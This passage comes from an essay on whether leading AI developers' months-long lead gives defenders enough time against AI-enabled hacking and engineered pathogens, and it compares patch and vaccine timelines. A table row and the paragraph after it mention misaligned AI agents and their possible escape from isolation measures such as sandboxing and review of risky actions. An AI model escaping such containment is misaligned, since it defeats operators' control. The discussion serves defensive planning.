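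In October, so many critical flaws became public in quick succession that people named the month "Black October". Nathan Lambert, who had until then seen little sign of serious harm from open models, says in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that AI's risks to computer security began to materialise that month. The disclosures left incident responders badly stretched, which Lambert takes as a sign that defenders are working hard to repair the internet. It is unclear from the disclosures whether open or closed models cause more harm, because defenders and attackers both find flaws and both use open and closed models.

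### Software and biology

Software defenders can copy a finished repair to millions of computers overnight, but there is no similar way to protect people from a disease. The Covid-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed, and regulators authorised the first widely used one about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Much of the underlying research was already years old, and most of the world's population had to wait until well into 2021 or later for a dose.

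The lag in biology is also less certain than in hacking. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes models that can troubleshoot virology experiments as well as experts can, and automated laboratories that reduce the need for practical skill. Nobody seems to have measured how many months followers trail in these abilities. OpenAI's gpt-oss nearly matched the company's best closed model on one biology test, so the lag may sometimes be close to zero.

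An attacker in biology needs more time as well, because making a weapon takes laboratory work that can easily fail. If attackers need *a* months after they get a capable model, the earlier condition for defences to be ready in time becomes

*n* + *r* + *f* ≤ *L* + *a*.

For Firefox, *a* was two days at most, so it makes almost no difference. In biology, *a* could be many months, especially for people without training. This improves safety, but AI help and automated laboratories both shorten *a*, and a vaccine's *f* includes clinical trials and manufacturing, which better AI can't speed up nearly as much.

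The leading developers' head start is four to seven months for hacking and unknown for biology. This head start gives defenders enough time to prepare for some dangers but far too little for others.

| Danger | Time defenders need | Is the head start enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in software whose owner repairs it and updates users automatically | Weeks | Usually, if updates go out within days of a fix |
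| Flaws in open-source software that volunteers maintain | Many months at the current pace | No, except for the most urgent repairs |
| Old equipment that is hard to replace, such as the water utility's | About two years in the earlier example | No |
| Accidents with AI agents | Days or weeks to restrict what an agent can do | Yes, if users act on the leaders' experience |
| A new pathogen made with AI help | About a year for a first vaccine at record speed, longer to distribute it | No |
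| A leading developer's own misaligned agents | Protection must be ready before the test begins | There is no head start |

The row on accidents is based more on reasoning than on results. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI advised customers to isolate their agents from important systems, test that isolation regularly and have risky actions reviewed before they happen. The same precautions work with a follower's model, and businesses have good reason to take them. They would also limit the damage from a follower's misaligned model, as long as it was no better at escaping than the models the precautions were designed for.

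More money could change the second row. If the leading developers paid engineers to review findings and write repairs for volunteer projects, maintainers might clear their backlog in months instead of years. Anthropic says it wants to shift its support from finding flaws towards repairing them and getting the repairs to users, and it is working with Alpha-Omega, a project that helps open-source maintainers handle reports. At present, a dollar probably achieves more when spent on review and repair than on finding more flaws.

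Money can't so easily cut the time needed to build biological defences to six months, so the work has to begin before any leader reports a dangerous model. Some of it, such as DNA screening and stockpiling protective equipment, doesn't depend on knowing the pathogen, so governments can start while the threat is still hypothetical. A government that waits for a leader's warning may have only a few months for this work, whereas one that started in 2025, when Toner judged that the buffer had already begun, would have had more than a year by now.
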